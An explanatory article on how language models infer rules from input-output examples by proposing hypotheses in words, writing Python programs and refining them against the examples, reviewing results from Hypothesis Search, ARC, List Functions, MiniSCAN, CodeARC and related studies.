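# How language models infer rules from examples by proposing hypotheses, writing programs and testing them

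## Finding a rule from a few examples

Program induction means inferring a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. For example, a spreadsheet user who wants to reformat a column of names can usually type two or three finished entries far more easily than the formula that would produce them. A program induction system tries to infer the formula from those entries. Researchers have worked on the problem since at least the 1970s, often under the name "programming by example". In the last few years, many have turned to large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text and code, because these models can suggest a rule in ordinary English and also write it as a program.

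*Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) defines the task using an unknown function f. The solver sees pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each yᵢ = f(xᵢ), and must produce the right outputs for some new inputs. These pairs are the given examples. Many papers call them "training examples", which can mislead because often no model trains on them. The new inputs are held-out inputs. The solver does not see their correct outputs and is judged on its answers for them. *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter goal, a program that agrees with f on every possible input. No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two agree on every input, so in practice *CodeARC* also tests on a finite number of inputs.

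A solver can reach an answer with or without an explicit rule. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, define induction as first finding a function that reproduces the given examples and then applying it to the new input. Direct prediction, which they call transduction, goes straight from the examples and the new input to an output. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the report on a puzzle-solving competition, makes the same distinction, with "program synthesis" as another name for induction. Anyone can run a candidate program on the given examples and reject it if it fails, but a predicted output can't be tested this way. However, direct prediction always yields some answer, while a search for a program can fail to find one.

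The method is a loop built around that check. The language model proposes hypotheses, which are candidate rules stated in words, and writes each one as a program, usually in the general-purpose language Python. A harness (the prompts, tools and control code around the model) runs the program on the given examples. If the program crashes or gives a wrong output, the harness shows the model the error message, or the wrong output beside the expected one, and asks for a revised program. It then selects a program that gets every given example right and applies it to the held-out input. If no program passes every example within a fixed number of rounds, Wang and colleagues use the one that passes the most. Variants of the loop have since spread widely. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the report on a later round of the same competition, calls the "refinement loop", in which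 a feedback signal repeatedly turns one program or model into a slightly better one, the defining theme of 2025.

### Rival rules for two examples

Here is a small task with two given examples:

- [5, 2, 8] gives [5, 8]
- [7, 1, 9, 4] gives [7, 9, 4]

"Remove the smallest number" fits both. So does "keep numbers greater than 2", since the only numbers to disappear are 2 and 1. "Delete the second item" fits as well, and it pays no attention to the size of the numbers at all. A fourth program contains no pattern whatever. It is a table that stores the two answers, looks up the input, and has nothing to return for any other list. All four are passing programs, meaning that they give the right output on every given example, and the check inside the loop cannot tell them apart. New inputs can:

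| Rule | Output for [6, 3, 1] | Output for [1, 6, 2, 7] |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the smallest number | [6, 3] | [6, 2, 7] |
| Keep numbers greater than 2 | [6, 3] | [6, 7] |
| Delete the second item | [6, 1] | [1, 2, 7] |
| Look up the stored answer | none | none |

Suppose the person who set the task meant "remove the smallest number". That is the intended rule, and the other three are unintended rules. If [6, 3, 1] is the only held-out input, "delete the second item" and the table are both false positives, meaning passing programs that give a wrong output on a held-out input. "Keep numbers greater than 2" gives the right output, so a benchmark with only that held-out input would count the task as solved, even though the solver had found an unintended rule.

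More examples can eliminate more unintended rules, but never all of them. A third example, in which [1, 6, 2, 7] gives [6, 2, 7], would eliminate all three unintended rules in the table above, but not a lookup table that stores the three examples. It also would not eliminate a program that removes the smallest number from every list except [3, 3, 9], for which it returns an empty list. A program can make such an exception for any list outside the examples, so the number of alternatives is unlimited. Chan and Cotterell (2026) note in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* that any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many programs that give different outputs on unseen inputs.

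Something other than the examples therefore has to settle the choice, and Chan and Cotterell name two things. The first is a prior, which assigns each rule a plausibility before anyone has seen an example. Most people would rank the program with the odd exception for [3, 3, 9] very low. The second is a description of which inputs matter. If a user's lists always have their smallest number in second place, it makes no practical difference to that user whether the system returns "delete the second item" or "remove the smallest number", though the choice could matter a great deal on other lists.

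### From hand-built languages to language models

Before language models, most systems handled the huge number of possible programs by searching only within a domain-specific language, a small programming language designed for one kind of task. The best-known product of this approach is FlashFill, the Microsoft Excel feature that completes a column from a few typed entries. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011), the paper behind FlashFill, describes a language for manipulating text with conditionals, loops and a limited form of pattern matching. Its algorithm finds a program in a fraction of a second on various benchmark examples, and it can rank the candidates when several fit the examples.

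The simplest way to search such a language is to try every program, starting with the shortest. *BUSTLE* (Odena, Shi and colleagues, 2020) shows how this works for text. One of its tasks is to turn "product area" into "PA". The search begins with the input and a few constants, such as a space, each counted as size 1. It then builds every expression of size 2, then size 3, and so on, by applying operations such as "join two strings", "take the leftmost characters" or "convert to upper case" to smaller expressions. It runs each new expression on all the given inputs and stops as soon as the results match the outputs. When two expressions give the same results on every example, the search keeps only one of them, which saves a lot of work. This also means that, among rival rules of the kind described above, it keeps only the smallest by default. *BUSTLE* adds a small neural network that estimates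 whether an intermediate result is likely to be a step towards the output, so that the search can leave unpromising ones until later. Even with that help, the system tried about 5 million expressions per attempt on a set of 38 tasks written to be difficult.

These languages take a lot of work to build, and they don't transfer between domains, so one designed for spreadsheet text is no use for pictures. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) reports that the winner of a 2020 competition on coloured-grid puzzles searched for sequences of operations drawn from a hand-made set of 142, and every operation was specific to grids.

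*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system designed to build its own programming language. The system starts with a few basic operations and a collection of tasks, then repeats a cycle of three phases. In the "wake" phase, it searches for programs that solve the tasks. In one "sleep" phase, it looks for fragments that recur across its solutions and adds them to its library as new operations. In the other sleep phase, it trains a neural network to predict, from a task's examples, which operations the solution will need. The difficulty of the search grows roughly as the number of plausible operations at each step raised to the power of the program's length. A richer library shortens the programs, and the network reduces the number of operations worth trying.

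The choice of language largely determines what a search can find, as their example of sorting a list shows. After six rounds of learning on a set of 109 list tasks, DreamCoder took under ten minutes to find a sorting program that makes five calls to its library. The same program needs 32 calls when written only in the basic operations, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it in that form. DreamCoder still had to learn a new library for each kind of task from a suitable collection of practice problems.

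Language models changed this because they already favour the kind of code that people write. *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (Li and Ellis, 2024) describes a basic procedure in which a model is prompted with the examples, many programs are sampled from it, and those that fail the examples are discarded. A domain-specific language focuses the search on programs that its engineer thought promising. A model trained on a lot of source code does something similar without the engineer, and can do it in Python, which can express any computation. In one illustration, the inputs are NY, CA and AK, and the outputs are New York, California and Alaska. The generated program is a lookup table that also includes states missing from the examples, because the model learned their abbreviations in training. A search over string operations could not find that information.

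These systems still used human knowledge about the domain. Li and colleagues gave their grid-puzzle models a Python library of routines for tasks such as detecting symmetries and extracting objects, though the models could also write any other code. The systems also still had to search for a correct program. The model that Li and Ellis trained for the purpose almost never wrote one on its first try and needed tens or hundreds of samples, though this is far fewer than the millions of expressions in *BUSTLE*.

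The move to Python also has a drawback. A more expressive language can state more of the rules that people have in mind, but also more rules that they do not intend. In Python, a couple of lines are enough to write a table that stores the two answers to the list puzzle. Nobody can write that table in a language whose only operations are, for example, filtering and sorting.

### The test sets

Most of the evidence about this method comes from eight collections of tasks. The list puzzle above resembles those in List Functions, a set of 250 tasks from cognitive science. In each task, a rule such as removing, duplicating or sorting items turns one list of numbers into another. Each task comes with eight given examples and eight held-out ones.

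The SyGuS strings (short for "syntax-guided synthesis") are 89 text-editing tasks that Odena and colleagues drew from the 2018 and 2019 rounds of a program synthesis competition. Wang and colleagues follow a convention of the field by treating every example as given and counting a program as correct if it passes them all. Their SyGuS results therefore involve no held-out inputs and cannot be used to detect false positives. Wang and colleagues also found mistakes in the examples of three of the tasks.

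Several of the other sets descend from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019 and which now goes by the name ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically two to five, in which some unstated rule transforms the first grid into the second. The solver must produce the output grid for one or more new inputs. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells and use up to ten colours, and the rules draw on notions that young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. There are 400 public "training" tasks and 400 public evaluation tasks, along with two hidden sets of 100. ("Training" here refers to whole tasks, not to the given examples within one.)

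*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) keeps the format but makes the rules harder. A task may combine several interacting rules, or apply one rule repeatedly so that each step depends on the result of the last. The rule may also depend on context. For example, the colour of a shape's outline may determine which side of the grid the shape moves to. Some tasks define their own symbols. In one, small rectangles with holes show which colour to give every shape with the same number of holes. The two hidden evaluation sets contain 120 tasks each, and every task in them was solved by at least two people from the general public.

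In *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) suspected that language models struggled with grids partly because a vertical object is split across several lines of text. They therefore made 1D-ARC, a set of ARC-style tasks with a single row of pixels. Its 18 types of task include moving a block three places to the right and recolouring blocks by size.

ConceptARC addresses a different worry, that a solver can get a counting puzzle right without being able to count. Moskvichev and colleagues chose 16 concepts, including "inside and outside" and "same and different", and made ten tasks by hand for each, with three test inputs per task. A solver gives good evidence of grasping a concept only if it does well across that concept's tasks.

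Unlike all of these sets, CodeARC lets the solver choose some of its examples. It consists of 1,114 hidden Python functions taken from existing collections of programming problems. The solver is given ten examples for each function and can ask for the function's output on other inputs. It can also submit a program to a testing tool, which searches for an input on which the program and the hidden function give different outputs and returns it as a counterexample if it finds one. In their main experiments, Wei and colleagues allow up to 30 input-output pairs and two submissions per function.

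*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives the player no examples. It consists of 135 turn-based games, 25 of them public, played on a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a cell, but gets no instructions or stated goal. It has to work out the rules and how to win by acting and watching what changes. The score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people new to the game.

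## Proposing rules in words and turning them into tested code

The loop of proposing, running and revising took its standard form in Hypothesis Search, which Wang and colleagues built around OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. Its main idea is to state each rule in English and then in Python. An English sentence can capture the key feature of a rule without the details, but it may be ambiguous and a computer cannot run it. A Python program runs on any input, but the model has to specify many small details to write one, which can make the pattern harder to find.

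### From 64 sentences to one program

This is the procedure for ARC's coloured-grid puzzles:

```
SOLVE(given examples, held-out input)
  sample 64 hypotheses in words, at temperature 1.0
  condense them into 8
  call WRITE_AND_TEST on each of the 8
  choose a program that passes every given example;
    if there is none, choose the one that passes the most
  run it on the held-out input

WRITE_AND_TEST(hypothesis, given examples)
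  sample 8 programs for the hypothesis, at temperature 0.7
  if one passes every given example, return it
  repeat up to 3 times:
    for each program:
      find the first given example that it fails
      show the model the error message,
        or the wrong output beside the expected one
      replace the program with the model's revision
      if the revision passes every given example, return it
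  return the program that passes the most given examples
```

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. At 0 the model almost always chooses the most likely next word, and at higher values it chooses unlikely ones more often. All 64 hypotheses come from the same prompt, so they differ only because of this randomness.

The prompt presents each grid as rows of numbers, with a key to the colours. It lists ideas that often matter in ARC, such as counting, symmetry and containment, and includes two other tasks with human-written rules. Those rules describe what the input grid looks like, how large the output grid is, and how to turn the input into the output. Wang and colleagues condensed the 64 results by asking GPT-4 to sort them into eight categories and write one specific rule for each. They also saved money in the feedback rounds by grouping programs that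 gave the same outputs on the given examples and revising only one program from each group.

In one task, the input is an 8 by 8 black grid containing a small coloured shape, and the output is a 3 by 6 grid with two copies of that shape side by side. One of GPT-4's hypotheses was to extract the shape and double its width by repeating it. The program written from this hypothesis finds the coloured cells, cuts out the smallest rectangle that contains them and joins two copies together.

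### What the words and the code contributed

Wang and colleagues tested several versions on 100 tasks picked at random from ARC's 400 public training tasks.

| Method | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 predicts the output directly | 17 |
| GPT-4 writes 64 programs without hypotheses | 23 |
| 8 condensed hypotheses, 8 programs each | 30 |
| A person picks a correct hypothesis from GPT-4's 64 | 33 |
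| A person writes the hypothesis | 45 |

The human-written rules came from an existing collection of ARC task descriptions. For comparison, the hand-built search program that won the 2020 competition solved 43 of the same 100 tasks. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the differences between the rows matter more than the scores themselves.

GPT-4 did much worse without code. When it wrote a hypothesis and then produced the output grid itself, without writing a program, it solved only 19% of the tasks. It also solved 19% when it applied human-written rules directly, compared with 45% when it turned those rules into programs.

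The benefit of the words is harder to judge on ARC, because of the feedback rounds:

| Source of the hypotheses | No feedback | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condensed from GPT-4's 64 | 24 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| Picked by a person | 26 | 31 | 33 | 33 |
| Written by a person | 38 | 44 | 45 | 45 |

Most of the gain came in the first round. Without feedback, programs written from the condensed hypotheses solved 24 tasks. The 64 programs written without hypotheses solved 23, and Wang and colleagues mention no feedback rounds for them. If they had none, most of the seven-task advantage came from revising programs, and GPT-4's condensed hypotheses added very little. Good hypotheses did help, since programs written from the human-written ones solved 38 tasks before any feedback.

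The evidence for the verbal step is better on two simpler test sets, the single-row puzzles of 1D-ARC and the number lists of List Functions:

| Test set | Direct prediction | Programs only | Hypotheses, then programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1D-ARC (108 tasks) | 39.6% | 61.1% | 73.1% |
| List Functions (100 tasks) | 31% | 59% | 69% |
| SyGuS strings (89 tasks) | not tested | 94.3% | 94.3% |

On 1D-ARC, GPT-4 wrote four programs for each of 16 hypotheses, and these 64 programs did better than 80 programs written without hypotheses. On List Functions, it wrote only one program for each of 64 hypotheses, because a correct hypothesis there almost always led to a correct program.

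On the SyGuS text-editing tasks, the verbal step didn't improve GPT-4's results, but there was little to improve. Without it, GPT-4 failed only five tasks, including the three with faulty examples. Hypotheses raised the score of the older and weaker GPT-3.5 on the same tasks from 80.9% to 86.5%, and its List Functions score from 46% to 57%. However, the method can't make up for a model's failure to find the pattern at all. GPT-3.5's hypotheses on ARC were mostly meaningless, and on 1D-ARC the full method scored 26.9%, against 25.9% for direct prediction.

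### Missing the rule and miscoding it

A person looked through GPT-4's hypotheses and found a correct one for 49 of the 100 ARC tasks. GPT-4 could recognise points, lines, rectangles, repetition and symmetry. It had trouble with more complex shapes, movement, scaling and very large grids. Sampling more hypotheses steadily increased the number of tasks with a correct one, though each extra sample helped less than the last.

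GPT-4 wrote a correct program for 33 of those 49 tasks (67%). It failed on the other 16 even though it had a correct rule to work from. One of these required a program to find an irregular shape and fill it in an irregular way, which is difficult even for a person to code.

GPT-4 solved only 45 of the 100 tasks even when it had a person's description of every rule, which points to the same weakness. This rate is not directly comparable to the 67% above, because that figure covers only the 49 tasks whose rules GPT-4 could already put into words, and those are probably easier than average.

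### The cost of testing every hypothesis

Wang and colleagues condensed the hypotheses because testing them was expensive. They estimated that testing one hypothesis, with eight programs and two rounds of feedback, cost up to $1.50. Testing all 64 would have cost up to $96 a task, or $9,600 for all 100 tasks. Testing eight condensed hypotheses costs at most $12 a task.

Wang and colleagues found that condensing the 64 original hypotheses made some rules vague and sometimes dropped the correct one. The model solved 30 tasks with condensed hypotheses, and 28 of those had a correct hypothesis among the original 64. It solved 33 when a person picked out a correct hypothesis from the 64. The researchers regard 33 as a rough lower bound on how many tasks testing all 64 would solve, because in their experiments a program that passed the given examples almost always got the held-out input right too.

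They also tried ranking the hypotheses so that they could discard the worst before writing any code. GPT-3, an older model, scored each hypothesis by how probable it made the given examples. Of the 21 tasks tested that had a correct hypothesis among the 64, only 10 had a correct one in the top 16, so keeping only those 16 would have discarded every correct hypothesis for the other 11. This suggests spending money on running more candidates before spending it on ranking them, especially as models get cheaper.

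### How much detail a hypothesis needs

A hypothesis also has to be specific enough for the model to turn it into code. In the task with the doubled shape, the condensed hypothesis was to expand or duplicate the shape "according to the specified pattern", but it didn't include a pattern. GPT-4 wrote a correct program anyway, probably because the prompt for writing programs also contained the examples. In another task, a person's description referred to a "color pattern" on the left of the grid. Another person looking at the grid would have understood this, but GPT-4 took it to mean the first three columns and wrote an incorrect program. It wrote a correct one from its own hypothesis, which called the same thing a "3x3 colored square".

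A hypothesis can also include details that are irrelevant to the rule. GPT-4's correct hypothesis for the doubled shape included the grid size (8 by 8) and the shape's possible colours (teal, red or blue) from the given examples. The program ignored these details and would work for a yellow shape in a larger grid, but a program that checked for those three colours would also have passed every given example.

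Adding a stage between the words and the code had mixed results. Wang and colleagues used Parsel, a technique in which GPT-4 first outlines the functions that a program needs, describes each in English, and then writes several versions of each so that the harness can try different combinations. This raised accuracy on 40 ARC tasks from 37.5% to 47.5% when GPT-4 worked from human-written rules, but lowered it from 92% to 69% on 13 tasks when GPT-4 worked from its own correct hypotheses, a difference of only three tasks. The researchers suspect that errors build up each time the model translates the rule into a new form.

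A much smaller change, to how the prompt described the grids, also affected GPT-4's accuracy. GPT-4 solved 37.5% of the 40 tasks when the prompt declared the grids to be arrays from NumPy, a Python library with ready-made operations for flipping and slicing grids, and 32.5% when the prompt called them plain lists. With lists, it stopped using those operations and wrote longer, more error-prone programs.

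### Getting hypotheses that differ

Sampling more hypotheses helps only if some of them are new. In *Generating Diverse Hypotheses for Inductive Reasoning*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024) counted how many different rules GPT-4o-mini had tried on the List Functions tasks it failed. They treated two programs as the same rule if both gave the same outputs for the same inputs. On average, 8 samples contained 2.92 distinct rules and 32 samples contained 7.89. About three quarters of the 32 were therefore repeats of a rule that had already failed.

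Raising the temperature makes the programs more varied, but it improves accuracy only up to a point. Lee and colleagues tried seven settings between 0 and 2. Accuracy rose up to a temperature of 1.0 and then levelled off, although the number of distinct programs kept growing for a little longer. At 1.67 and 2.0, many responses no longer contained a usable Python function. Excluding the least likely words prevented this but also removed the extra variety. *An Incomplete Loop* (2024) reports an even narrower useful range for Llama models. At a temperature of 1, they usually gave the same hypothesis all five times, while higher values produced many more nonsensical or badly formatted hypotheses, so the researchers settled on 1.0625.

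Lee and colleagues' own method, Mixture of Concepts, changes the prompt instead:

1. The harness shows the model the given examples and asks for a numbered list of simple concepts that might help to find the rule.
2. It puts each concept into a separate prompt as a hint, together with the examples.
3. The model writes a hypothesis and a program for each hint.
4. The harness runs the programs and submits one that passes every given example.

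This works because a model writing a list has the earlier items in its context and tends to avoid repeating them. In one task, the correct output is the length of the input list. The first concept, "arithmetic operations", led to a wrong rule, while the fourth, about counting and length, led to the right one. The prompts in step 3 don't depend on each other, so the harness can run them all at once.

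With eight hypotheses per task, the method raised average accuracy across four test sets for all four models Lee and colleagues tested. GPT-4o-mini went from 39.2% to 43.7%, GPT-4o from 47.6% to 50.9%, Llama 3.1 70B from 39.6% to 44.6% and Qwen2.5 72B from 43.7% to 47.8%. The list of concepts might have helped simply by making the model think before answering. To test this, the researchers had each model produce a single hypothesis at temperature 0, where variety cannot matter, and most of the benefit disappeared. But GPT-4o-mini still gained four points, so variety may not fully explain its improvement.

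Using each concept as a hint more than once also helped. With 32 hypotheses in total, GPT-4o-mini averaged 52.0% using 16 concepts twice each, 47.8% using 32 concepts once each, and 45.4% with no concepts. A second attempt gives the model another chance to code a good idea correctly. On two especially hard tasks, Mixture of Concepts found the rule with 64 samples after more than 500 ordinary samples had failed. Those are best cases, and the benefit is usually closer to halving the number of hypotheses needed for the same accuracy.

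### When the model's prior outweighs the examples

Repetition is partly caused by the model's prior. A strong prior helps when the intended rule is common, but it can also keep the model from learning much from the examples.

Liu, Yu and He (2024), in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, tested this by removing the examples. They asked models for hypotheses about five everyday classification problems, such as what distinguishes genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, or funny Reddit posts from unfunny ones, and measured how well each hypothesis sorted new cases. GPT-4o's best hypotheses averaged 68.56% accuracy with 30 labelled examples in the prompt and 68.62% with none. Two other models gave similar results. Even reversing every label usually changed accuracy by less than three percentage points, although accuracy on the hotel reviews fell by about 4.5 points.

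The examples were still useful for choosing between hypotheses. When Liu and colleagues scored GPT-4o's hypotheses on labelled data and had the model improve the best ones, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.8%, even though the prompt contained no examples. This fits the approach in Hypothesis Search, where the model proposes candidates from its prior knowledge and they are then tested against the data. However, these topics were familiar ones, covered extensively in the model's training data, whereas the rule of a List Functions task can't be guessed without seeing its examples.

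*MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) tests how models infer rules when their prior is strong and wrong. It alters the rules of arithmetic, for example by making "+" mean multiplication, and asks models to work out new sums from examples. A control version replaces the operators with capital letters, so "5 + 4" becomes "5 A 4". The model has to infer what the symbol means in both versions, but only the real operators have a familiar meaning that it must ignore. With eight examples, Qwen2.5 72B scored 96.4% on the letters and 28.8% on the swapped operators. With 512 examples, it scored 99.6% and 44.5%.

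O'Brien and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 14B on sets of 64 examples. When each example followed a different rule, the model fell back on ordinary arithmetic in 44.5% of its answers, compared with 14.5% when all 64 followed the same altered rule. The consistency evidently affected its answers, even though it often failed to find the rule. The models had therefore not simply treated the strange examples as mistakes.

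Newer models also do better with more examples. GPT-5's score across all nine kinds of alteration rose from 73.7% with eight examples to 87.7% with 512. When there are very few examples, some answers marked wrong follow a different rule that also fits the examples. O'Brien and colleagues turned the models' explanations into programs and gave credit for any rule that reproduced both the examples and the model's answer. This raised GPT-5's score by 59 points with one example and by almost nothing with 16 or more.

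The models in these tests answered directly, without running a program on the examples. In Hypothesis Search, a program that treats "+" as ordinary addition would fail on the given examples, so it would never be run on the held-out input. With this check, a misleading prior often wastes samples instead of producing a wrong answer. Testing on the examples still can't distinguish between rules that fit all of them.

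A model's apparent confidence in a rule is also a poor guide to whether the rule is right. Chan and Cotterell sampled many programs for each CodeARC function from six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They grouped programs that behaved alike and treated each group's share of the total as the model's confidence in that rule. If the models were well calibrated, a group with an 80% share would be right about 80% of the time. For every model, the largest group was right far less often than its share implied. CodeARC's hidden functions may not be the ones people would find most natural, so the models might look better calibrated on other tasks. Even so, a rule may recur in the samples only because the model tends to produce it.

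One response is to write down a prior explicitly instead of relying on how often the model repeats itself. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, score each hypothesis h after the examples e₁, …, e_T using Bayes' rule:

p(h | e₁, …, e_T) ∝ p(h) × p(e₁ | h) × … × p(e_T | h)

The first factor, p(h), is higher for rules with a short English description. The others depend on how well the rule's program matches each example. In the list puzzle from the previous section, "remove the smallest number" and the version with an exception for [3, 3, 9] both fit the examples, but p(h) would favour the first because its description is shorter. It would do little to separate "remove the smallest number" from "delete the second item", which is just as short.

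Their system keeps a small pool of hypotheses and revises it as each new example arrives, with the earlier hypotheses in the prompt. They built it to imitate people. On the 250 List Functions tasks, with only five proposals at a time, it predicted which rules people find easy or hard far better than an earlier system that searched up to 500,000 programs. Like people, it was also swayed by the order of the examples. People who see 30, 31 and 33 first tend to settle on "numbers around 30" and stick to it, even though the later numbers (24, 21, 36 and 39) are all multiples of three. If 31 comes near the end, they settle on multiples of three and ignore it. Someone who only wants the correct rule would do better to avoid this effect, for instance by starting again with all the examples together.

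### Whether longer reasoning helps

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, proposed worse rules in four games than models without long reasoning. The researchers showed eight models short records of play in chess, Texas Hold'em, dice and blackjack, and asked them to state the rules. Some rules were ordinary and others were invented, such as a chess piece that moves any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Most models got more than 90% of the ordinary rules right. On one of the invented chess rules, models without long reasoning, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, scored 55–65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%.

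Jin and colleagues explain this with a simple model of how errors travel along a chain of reasoning. Let eₖ be the distance between the model's belief and the right answer after step k. Then

eₖ = (1 − γₖαₖ) eₖ₋₁ − γₖεₖ

Here γₖ, between 0 and 1, is how far the step moves the belief. The alignment αₖ, between −1 and 1, measures whether the step addresses a useful question, and εₖ is random error in answering it. If γₖ is 0.5, a perfectly aligned step (αₖ = 1) halves the existing error, while a misleading one (αₖ = −0.5) increases it by a quarter. Both also add some noise. From this they derive a U-shaped curve, in which more reasoning first reduces the expected error and then increases it.

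The U shape depends on the steps being different. If every step has the same γ and draws its alignment and noise independently from the same distributions, then under the equation the expected squared error either keeps falling or keeps rising as steps are added. For a middle length to be best, later steps must be worse than earlier ones. That may well happen in a long chain of reasoning, but the equation alone does not show that it does.

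In the reasoning that Jin and colleagues could inspect, 40–61% of the failures, depending on the game and model, came from using arithmetic where it did not belong, such as treating card suits or chess pieces as numbers. Other common errors were generalising from too few moves and inventing rules that the record did not support. The researchers then tried three remedies together. They gave the models a template for identifying the pieces, proposing rules and checking them against new cases, added worked examples that avoided numbers, and limited each answer to 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Accuracy rose by 20–40% on several invented rules in chess and dice, and the reasoning models overtook the others in most of the games.

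One weakness of the comparison is that most of the pairs differ in more than reasoning. The test used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, much smaller than DeepSeek-V3, and compared Grok-3-Mini with the full Grok-2. Another is that GPT-4o, one of the models tested, judged whether each stated rule matched the intended one. Nobody ran the rules on the recorded moves, so the models never got the kind of feedback that Hypothesis Search provides.

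Reasoning models did better on other tests. In *MIR-Bench*, Yan, Ling and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 6,930 problems based on hidden Python functions, each with 4 to 2,048 examples. OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, clearly came first, but the best score was below 70% and most models scored below 40%. On O'Brien and colleagues' altered arithmetic, the reasoning models GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano scored 73.7% and 61.5% with eight examples, while no other model scored above 42.3%. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) used logic puzzles and found that techniques for improving reasoning help moderately.

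The type of rule probably explains some of this disagreement. A tendency to calculate hurts a model when the hidden rule concerns card suits but helps when the rule comes from a collection of programming exercises. Newer models still have difficulty inferring rules from evidence. *CL-bench* (2026) found that models solved about 6% fewer tasks when they had to discover a rule from data or by acting in a simulation than when the rule was in the material they were given. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data but only 16.8% of those based on observations.

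A method that tests many candidates is also better judged by whether the correct rule appears anywhere in the set than by accuracy on a single answer. Piriyakulkij and colleagues avoided reasoning models for this reason, arguing that their training rewards one best answer when the method needs many plausible ones. They did not test this claim by swapping a reasoning model into their system. The studies by Jin and colleagues and by Yan and colleagues scored one answer per problem, so their results cannot settle the question.

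## Running a rule as code or letting the model apply it

Once a model has found a rule, the harness can have it write the rule as a program and then run the program, or have it apply the rule itself. The harness can also skip the rule and have the model predict the output directly. Any of these would probably work for removing the smallest number from a list of five, but the choice can matter a lot for harder rules. In Hypothesis Search, GPT-4 solved more than twice as many ARC tasks when it turned human-written rules into programs as when it applied them directly.

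### When a model misapplies its own rule

*Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4 could apply rules it had proposed. The procedure resembles Hypothesis Search, but the model revises the rule instead of the program. In each of up to three rounds, GPT-4 proposes up to five rules, and an interpreter (ordinary software that applies a rule the same way every time) runs them on the given examples. Only the best rule is kept. If it fails any example, GPT-4 receives the errors and proposes new rules.

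The experiments used four test sets. In ACRE, the model works out which objects set off a machine. In MiniSCAN, it learns to translate commands made of invented words from only 14 examples. The others were List Functions and MiniARC, a version of ARC with 5 by 5 grids. For List Functions and MiniARC, GPT-4 translated its rule into Python, and an interpreter ran the code. For ACRE and MiniSCAN, it wrote rules in a fixed format that software could apply directly.

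The table gives the percentage of held-out inputs each method got right and the percentage of tasks on which it got every held-out input right.

| Test set | Direct prediction: inputs | Direct prediction: whole tasks | Rule run by interpreter: inputs | Rule run by interpreter: whole tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 64.0 | 28.0 | 82.5 | 59.0 |
| MiniSCAN | 61.7 | 0.0 | 93.3 | 85.0 |
| List Functions | 65.1 | 39.6 | 71.2 | 61.2 |
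| MiniARC | 33.1 | 13.8 | 18.7 | 14.6 |

Direct prediction got most of the MiniSCAN inputs right but never got every input in a task right. Qiu and colleagues suspect that some of its correct answers did not come from the underlying rule. The low task scores don't prove this, because a model that applies the right rule but gets one input in ten wrong would still fail more than half of all tasks with eight held-out inputs. Running the right rule as a program avoids these occasional errors.

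The researchers then replaced the interpreter in the last step with GPT-4, which had to apply its own final rules to the held-out inputs. Accuracy fell, and on MiniSCAN the share of completed tasks dropped from more than 80% to almost zero. Translating a MiniSCAN command means applying several grammar rules in the right order, often to the result of an earlier step, so one mistake can make the whole answer wrong. GPT-4 also judged its rules poorly during the search. When it checked and revised its own answers without an interpreter, it completed 52% of the List Functions tasks and none of the MiniSCAN tasks.

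The interpreter had an advantage except on MiniARC, where direct prediction got many more grids right, possibly because some of the puzzles depend heavily on matching visual patterns. GPT-4 also struggled to find good rules for these puzzles, and running a bad rule exactly does not improve it. In one puzzle, people described a yellow object that drops and clears any row it completes, as in Tetris, while GPT-4 listed conditions about individual cells and their neighbours.

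GPT-4 did substantially worse on List Functions when Qiu and colleagues introduced errors into the examples by changing one or two numbers in one of the eight outputs. Warning it about possible errors helped only partly. People's scores also fell, but by less. The loop itself contributes to the problem, because the correct rule fails a faulty example while a rule with a special exception can pass it. GPT-4 already tended to add exceptions when it revised a rule. In one case it changed "remove 2" to "remove 6 if it is present, and otherwise remove 2".

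GPT-4 also did worse on MiniSCAN when invented words such as "dax" translated into other invented words such as "zup" instead of English colour names, although the grammar stayed the same. The choice of words doesn't affect an interpreter, so the drop must have come from the rules GPT-4 proposed.

### Whether stating a rule improves the model's answer

Writing down a rule might help a model answer even without an interpreter. *An Incomplete Loop* tested this by comparing answers based on examples alone with those based on examples and a rule. In the simplest tasks, the model was given five input-output pairs from a function such as f(x) = 20x − 13 and had to give the output for a new x. GPT-4-turbo got 30% right from the examples alone and 96% when the prompt also contained the true function. Rules it generated itself also raised its accuracy a good deal. One multiplication and one addition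 are evidently much easier for a model to carry out than the chain of steps in MiniSCAN.

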